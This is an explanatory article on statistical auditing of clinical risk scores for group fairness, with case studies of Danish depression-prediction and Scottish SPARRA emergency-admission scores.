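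A standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.81 for an AUROC of 0.70 measured in a group of 100 people, 34 of whom reoffend. The model could therefore be only slightly better than guessing for this group, or quite good. Reducing the margin of error to 0.02 would require about 3,200 people from the group, more than three times the size of the whole test set. Calibration is no easier to judge, because even if every score were correct, the share who reoffend could easily be 9 percentage points above or below the average score by chance.

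With 41 intervals, about two would miss the true value even if the method worked perfectly. The calibration plot shows the groups with the best and worst DRMSCE, but the estimates are so noisy that these groups may rank at the extremes largely by chance.

Petersen and colleagues conclude that having enough people from each group is at least as important in the test data as in the training data. Petersen (2023) published the code for the simulation and the Catalan analysis in *risk-score-fairness*, and the dataset is public, so others can repeat both.

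### The same bias in heart attack data

Clinical researchers often measure calibration with absolute rather than squared errors, but the correction in DRMSCE does not work for absolute errors. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) proposed a correction that works for them in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. They study the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average distance between a smoothed calibration curve and the line of perfect calibration.

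They demonstrated the bias with data from GUSTO-I, a trial with 40,830 heart attack patients, 7 percent of whom died within 30 days. They developed one set of models on 8,830 patients and another on only 500, and then tested the same models on samples of different sizes. The table shows the average ICI over 100 repetitions, per thousand:

| Patients in the test sample | Models from 8,830 patients | The same, corrected | Models from 500 patients | The same, corrected |
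|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| 8,000 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 16.0 |
| 32,000 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

The measured error of the better models fell from 13.0 to 4.4 although the models had not changed. At 500 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have had a measured error of 12.0. This can distort comparisons between groups. If a model were as good as the better ones for a group of 500 and as bad as the worse ones for a group of 32,000, its measured errors would be 13.0 and 15.9. The groups would look fairly similar, although the real error would be about four times as large in the second.

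The bias arises because taking absolute values makes negative estimates positive, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues call folding. Suppose the model's true error at some score is 0.01, and two samples give estimates of 0.04 and −0.02. The estimates average 0.01, the true error, but their absolute values average 0.03. If the true error is large compared with the noise, hardly any estimates are negative and the bias disappears.

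The correction they recommend, Global Inversion, works backwards from the folded result. It multiplies the whole error curve by a factor k between 0 and 1, chosen so that a true curve of this size would, after noise and folding, produce the observed average. If the true error at one point is e and the standard error σ, the expected absolute estimate is:

μ(e, σ) = σ√(2/π) exp(−e²/2σ²) + e[2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

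Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program finds the k at which the average of μ(kê, σ) over all patients equals the observed average of |ê|, where ê is each patient's estimated error. If the observed average is no higher than noise alone would produce, k is 0. In a worked example with 248 people, the raw ICI was 0.055 and noise alone would have given 0.043. The method found k = 0.68 and returned 0.038.

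In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, Global Inversion removed between half and two thirds of the bias, depending on how the curve was smoothed. It sometimes overcorrected when the miscalibration was real and fairly large, which could make individual estimates slightly less accurate. In the GUSTO data, the corrected values still change with sample size, but far less than the raw ones.

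### Bootstrapping can bring the bias back

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also warn about bootstrap intervals for the ICI. Folding occurs again in each bootstrap sample, which shifts the whole interval upwards. The interval can never include zero, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

DRMSCE has a similar problem. Take a bin of n people who all have the score s, and let ȳ be the share who fall ill. Drawing n people from this bin with replacement raises the average squared gap from (s − ȳ)² to (s − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n. The correction then subtracts ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n on average, which leaves (s − ȳ)², the squared gap before any correction. The correction therefore removes only the noise from resampling, and the noise in the original sample remains. In the example with 7 ill people out of 10, the corrected squared error is 0.017, but its bootstrap average is 0.04.

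This result is exact only for the squared error with fixed bins. Petersen and colleagues also take the square root, search for the number of bins and report the median, which can change the size of the shift. But the shift could still be large in small groups. For a perfectly calibrated score in a group with a 34 percent base rate and 20 people per bin, the bootstrapped squared error would average about 0.01, which corresponds to a calibration error of 0.1. The DRMSCE values for the small Catalan groups are therefore probably too high as well as uncertain.

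In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) tested bootstrap intervals for a closely related metric, whose formula is the same as the one above when everyone in a bin has the same score. When the true error was small, the intervals from simulated samples of 100 contained it much less often than they should have. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated error was 4.5 percent and the bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3 percent, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The interval Sun and colleagues developed ran from 0 to 8.3 percent, so the model may be perfectly calibrated.

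An analyst could avoid much of the problem by reporting the DRMSCE of the original sample, with an interval of this kind, instead of the bootstrap median. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying their correction within each bootstrap sample, but say that the accuracy of the resulting intervals still needs testing. One correction per bootstrap sample is not enough, at least for squared errors.

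### Comparing groups by ratios

Clinical studies continue to use uncorrected calibration errors. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, used about 8.9 million hospital admissions in Ontario to predict which patients would stay longer than medically necessary. They compared women with men, rural with urban residents, and people from areas with high residential instability with everyone else. For each pair, they divided one group's ECE by the other's and treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. After they recalibrated the scores separately by level of residential instability, the ratio was 0.975 for sex and between 1.21 and 1.36 for the other two comparisons.

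They gave no confidence intervals and argued that estimates from such a large test set should be stable. The test set contained about a tenth of the patients, so small-sample bias probably had little effect on these ratios. But a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. Errors of 0.002 and 0.003 have a ratio of 1.5 and would fail the test, while errors of 0.10 and 0.12 have a ratio of 1.2 and would pass, although the difference between them is twenty times as large.

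In smaller datasets, Ghazalbash and colleagues' method would also pick up differences in group size. If a model is perfectly calibrated for two groups, one ten times as large as the other, and both have the same number of bins, the smaller group's average ECE is about 3.2 times the larger group's.

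## A Danish depression score and a Scottish score in use

The Catalan dataset was too small to show whether the model was fair. The paper's second real dataset, from Danish national registers, is about a hundred times larger. Petersen and colleagues used it to predict who would be diagnosed with major depressive disorder.

### Prediction in 886 groups

The registers cover people aged 15 and over from 2000 to 2018. For each year, Petersen and colleagues took everyone with a new entry for depression as a case and drew controls from people without such a diagnosis that year. They built two separate cohorts of about 240,000 people each, half cases and half controls. They trained the model on one cohort, calibrated it on a third of the other, and tested it on the remaining 160,000 or so people.

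The inputs are age, gender, a registered same-sex partnership or change of sex, whether the person lives alone, household income, education, immigrant background, marital status, region and the number of house moves that year. None of them describes a person's health. Combinations of up to three characteristics gave 886 groups with at least 2,000 people each in the test data.

Overall, the AUROC was above 0.7 and the calibration error (DRMSCE) was below 0.01. But the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups, which is more than chance would produce. For a group of 2,000 people, half of them cases, the margin of error is about 0.025, so chance would spread the AUROCs of 886 such groups over a range of only about 0.07.

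Part of the range probably arises because every characteristic that defines a group is also an input to the model. Among women over 65 who live alone, three of the inputs are the same or nearly the same for everyone, so the model has to use the others to distinguish cases from controls.

Petersen and colleagues also found that some groups were clearly better calibrated than others, and that the worse-calibrated groups tended to be small. Their bootstrap could produce some of this pattern by itself. With 10 bins and a perfectly calibrated score, it would give a calibration error of about 0.03 in a group of 2,000, but only about 0.004 in the whole test set.

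The differences in AUROC matter when care is scarce. As with groups C and D earlier, if the inputs carry little information about a group's members, a calibrated model gives them scores close to the group's average, so a clinic that starts with the highest scores reaches them later. In the depression data, too, groups with higher AUROCs tended to get more extreme scores and be selected earlier.

Nobody has used this score on patients. The University of Copenhagen's *The blind use of AI in healthcare can lead to invisible discrimination* (2023) describes a hypothetical scenario in which the researchers acted as a start-up offering the tool to Danish municipalities. The university gives different figures from those in the paper. It reports that the algorithm learned from the health data of six million Danes, about 200,000 of whom had a depression diagnosis, and that the algorithm's ability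 to identify risk varied by up to 15 percent between groups.

Six million is probably the number of people in the registers, since the training cohort had only about 240,000 people and the inputs were demographic. The 15 percent probably refers to the AUROC range, which runs from 0.60 in the worst group to 0.75 in the best. The model therefore ranks a random case above a random control 60 percent of the time in the worst group and 75 percent of the time in the best, but this does not mean that it finds 15 percent fewer cases in the worst group. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing is two and a half times as large in the best group as in the worst.

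### From the sample to the population

Half the people in the study are cases, but far fewer than half of all Danes receive a depression diagnosis in a given year. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a person in the general population has a 50 percent risk. Suppose the yearly incidence is 1 percent. There are then 99 people without a diagnosis for each person with one, whereas the sample has one for one. To convert a score s into a population risk p, one divides the odds by 99:

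p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × (0.01 / 0.99)

| Score in the balanced sample | Odds in the sample | Risk in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.3% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROCs still apply if the controls are typical of people without a diagnosis. The calibration result no longer applies, because a DRMSCE below 0.01 shows only that the scores are accurate for a population in which half the people are cases. A doctor who read them as ordinary percentages would overstate an average patient's risk fiftyfold. EUR, the measure of under-representation, would also change, because it averages over thresholds drawn from the scores in the sample, where healthy people with low scores are much rarer than in the country as a whole.

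### Diagnoses and costs as stand-ins for illness

Correcting the odds does not help with people whose depression no doctor has diagnosed, because they count as healthy in the data. Suppose 10 percent of people in each of two groups become depressed, and doctors diagnose 80 percent of those cases in one group and 40 percent in the other. A score that predicts diagnoses perfectly will average 8 percent in the first group and 4 percent in the second. It will pass every calibration test against the registers, and a clinic that ranks people by it will favour the group whose illness doctors already recognise more often.

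Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics can fail to detect any amount of unfairness if the data are biased. They add that a yes-or-no outcome does not record severity. If two groups have the same number of cases but the cases in one are more severe, equal representation among the people selected may not be fair.

A well-known American example shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one whose score predicted the cost of care. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* that the score was approximately calibrated for costs across racial groups. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the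 score understated their need for care, which an auditor could not have found by comparing predicted with actual costs.

Modenesi and colleagues used public synthetic data from that study and converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness. They found no detectable error overall. When they grouped similar patients together, however, the score underpredicted illness for the sickest third of patient-years and overpredicted it for the rest. The underprediction occurred in both races but affected Black patients more often, because they were over-represented in that third. Within that third, the score also treated similarly sick Black and white patients differently. Better predictions for the sickest patients would address the underprediction but might leave this racial difference.

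### A score in national use

SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's probability of an emergency hospital admission within the next year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80 percent of the population, and general practitioners use it to plan preventive care. Version 3, in national use since 2012, draws on age, sex, local deprivation, hospital records and prescriptions. Scores run from 1 to 99, and according to NHS Scotland's *What is SPARRA?*, a patient with a score of 50 percent has about a 1 in 2 chance of admission. The Danish score would need the odds correction to be read this way.

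In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) audited version 3 of the score on 4.3 million people, using scores for 1 May 2016 and emergency admissions and deaths over the following year. The audit is independent of Petersen and colleagues, but not of the score's owner, Public Health Scotland, which helped to fund it and employs several of the coauthors.

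The scores were generally well calibrated in groups defined by age, sex, deprivation and place of residence, but error rates differed. The published article shows these differences only as curves. In the table, the AUROCs come from Thoma and colleagues' preprint, and the scales of its plots give the approximate size of the largest gaps in what they call the false negative rate:

| Groups compared | AUROC | Largest gap in "false negative rate", approximate |
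|---|---|---|
| Over 65 / under 25 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 12 points |
| White / non-white | 0.71 / 0.70 | 5 points |
| Most / least deprived fifth | 0.77 / 0.77 | 4 points |
| Urban / rural | 0.78 / 0.76 | 1 point |
| Mainland / island | 0.77 / 0.78 | under 1 point |
| Men / women | 0.77 / 0.78 | under half a point |

In each row, the first group has the higher rate. The term needs care, because this is not the false negative rate that separation concerns. Thoma and colleagues take the people with scores below a cutoff c and ask what share of them had the outcome:

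P(Y = 1 | R < c, G = g)

Statisticians usually call this the false omission rate. Separation starts from the people who had the outcome and asks what share of them scored below the cutoff:

P(R < c | Y = 1, G = g)

One of the two rates can be worse for older people while the other is worse for younger people. Suppose that, of 1,000 older people, 500 have a 30 percent risk of an emergency admission and 500 have an 8 percent risk. Of 1,000 younger people, 100 have a 30 percent risk and 900 have a 3 percent risk. The scores match these risks exactly, and the cutoff is 10 percent. Among people below the cutoff, 8 percent of the older group have an admission, compared with 3 percent of the younger group, so the older group looks worse off. But the cutoff misses 40 of the 190 older people who have an admission (21 percent) and 27 of the 57 younger people who do (47 percent), so by this rate the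 younger group looks worse off.

For a calibrated score, the false omission rate is the average score of the people below the cutoff. It is higher in any group whose low scorers are at greater risk, even if the score is perfect. The 12-point gap between old and young is therefore not evidence that SPARRA serves old people badly.

Thoma and colleagues also think the gaps do not indicate a problem with the score, and advise against removing them. Removing them would make predictions less accurate overall, and it may be impossible to satisfy several fairness conditions at once. They see no obvious way that equal error rates would improve the population's well-being. A practitioner who wants to find the people most likely to have an emergency admission should use the same threshold for everyone.

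That advice is correct for the task as they state it, but preventive care is meant for people it can help, who may not be those at highest risk. Among people with scores below 10 percent who were nevertheless admitted to hospital or died, accidents, self-harm and other external causes were over-represented, especially in men, under-25s and people from the most deprived areas. Hospital records and prescriptions are of little use for predicting who will have an accident, and a medication review would rarely prevent one. Respiratory admissions were easier to predict in most groups.

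### Doubts about the ethnicity results

The abstract describes the score as well calibrated across subgroups, but the discussion makes an exception for ethnicity. Ethnicity is missing for 11.5 percent of people, whose average age is 62, compared with about 41 for the others. Public Health Scotland took some of the ethnicity data from records of the COVID-19 vaccination programme, which began more than four years after the scores were calculated. People who died in the first year count as having had the outcome, but they died before that programme began. The groups with a recorded ethnicity may therefore contain too few deaths, which would make the scores look too high for both white and non-white people.

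The recorded ethnicities also look doubtful. About a quarter of them are non-white, yet Thoma and colleagues describe the cohort as whiter than Scotland, where far less than a quarter of the population is non-white. The AUROCs for both ethnic groups are well below the overall 0.77, and it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the missing people and how much to the score.

### The two audits compared

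Both studies measure calibration and discriminative ability in each group. Thoma and colleagues judge calibration from curves with confidence bands rather than from a single number such as DRMSCE. The smallest group has 80,000 people, so small-sample bias is a minor concern for the groups as a whole, but it could still matter at high scores, which few people have.

They are less careful about uncertainty in one place, where the preprint gives the same AUROC standard error, 0.00047, for the 4.2 million people on the mainland and the 80,000 on the islands. The islands' standard error should be about seven times as large, so the 0.01 difference in AUROC between the two groups is much less certain than it appears from the printed figures.

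Thoma and colleagues also adjust for age, sex and deprivation, which Petersen and colleagues do not do in their case studies. After adjustment, the gap in the false omission rate between urban and rural residents shrank, but the gap between mainland and island residents grew. But Thoma and colleagues compare groups by only one characteristic at a time, whereas Petersen and colleagues combine up to three. A problem that affects only young men in deprived areas could be hidden in the separate averages for young people, men and deprived areas.

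### Finding groups that nobody listed

Even 886 groups cover only the characteristics that the researchers chose in advance. Neher and Wolfson's unfairness tree searches for groups whose risk a model predicts poorly. It sorts the patients by each characteristic, such as age, and compares the cumulative curves of predicted and observed events. If people under 60 account for 30 percent of the predicted deaths but 40 percent of the actual ones, the model underestimates their risk relative to that of older people. The method splits the patients where the two curves differ most, if the difference is larger than chance would explain, and then repeats the search within each part. In models of death after a heart attack, it repeatedly selected age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

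Both curves end at 100 percent, so a model that halved everyone's predicted risk would not make them diverge. An auditor would have to check the average error separately.

Modenesi and colleagues form their groups without looking at the score's errors. They train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome, and group patients who land in the same final branches of many trees. Then they measure the score's average error in each group on separate data, with confidence intervals that hold for all groups jointly. If a group has too few people or expected events, they report it as untested. In simulations where the score was wrong for one demographic group, their combined method located the error better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse than a method based on the score's errors when those errors were unrelated to what predicts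 the outcome.

### What to do about a gap

If an auditor finds that a score works badly for a group, the remedy depends on the cause. In their companion article on equal performance in medical machine learning, the four authors warn against assuming that the group was too small in the training data. If the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way in all groups, a model can learn about a small group from data on the other groups. If they don't, a flexible model could in principle learn each group's pattern, but ordinary training methods tend to favour the majority. Algorithms designed for fairness can help in that case.

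Algorithms cannot supply information that the data lack. If the inputs are noisier or less relevant for one group, an algorithm can equalise performance only by making predictions worse for the others. Here the four authors again favour better data over changes to the algorithm. Health records would be an obvious addition to the depression score. Finding the cause of unequal performance in a particular case is still difficult, and they consider this the largest gap in the research.

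They recommend starting with biases in the outcome and in the selection of people, because these can make measured performance too low or too high. A correct prediction counts as an error if the recorded diagnosis is wrong, and a model that has learned to reproduce doctors' mistakes looks better than it is.

### Auditing a deployed score

An auditor of SPARRA would therefore first ask what an emergency admission represents. An islander far from a hospital may stay at home with an illness that would lead to admission in Glasgow. If so, a score calibrated to admissions would understate islanders' need for care, and comparing the score with a measure of illness would be more informative than another calibration curve.

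The test data must contain enough people from each group at the scores that matter for decisions. General practitioners once received incentives to review patients with SPARRA scores between 40 and 60, to find people they did not already know were at high risk. To measure the admission rate in that band to within 2 percentage points, an auditor would need about 2,400 people from each group. Even a large group may not have that many if few of its members have high scores. The auditor can report calibration and AUROC with an interval for each group, and an interval for any difference that will influence a decision.

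The same band determines which patients are selected for attention. A patient with a score of 70 falls outside it, so results for everyone above a cutoff of 40 would include patients who are not selected. The auditor should compare each group's share of the patients in the band with its share of the patients who could benefit from a review.

Thoma and colleagues did not study the decisions that doctors make with the score, so their audit does not show whether it improves care. Those decisions can also distort the audit. If the score correctly gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk of admission and their doctors prevent a quarter of the expected admissions, only 30 patients are admitted and the score appears to be 10 percentage points too high. A fair score can therefore look miscalibrated for a group that receives better preventive care than another. Neher and Wolfson address this by estimating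 what would have happened without treatment, which requires good data on who was treated and why.

Retraining on such data can do harm, because the new model would give those patients lower scores and their doctors might stop the care that was working. The research group behind the next version of SPARRA has studied withholding some patients' scores so that their outcomes show the untreated risk. This raises ethical problems, since those patients may miss care. Holm, quoted by the University of Copenhagen, thinks it may be necessary to document a benefit to patients before anyone invests in such an algorithm.

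These checks will soon be needed again in Scotland. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) introduced version 4, which predicts admissions more accurately than earlier versions, and announced its national deployment. In April 2026, the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland* still listed the replacement of version 3 as coming soon. An amendment to the EU's AI Act has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
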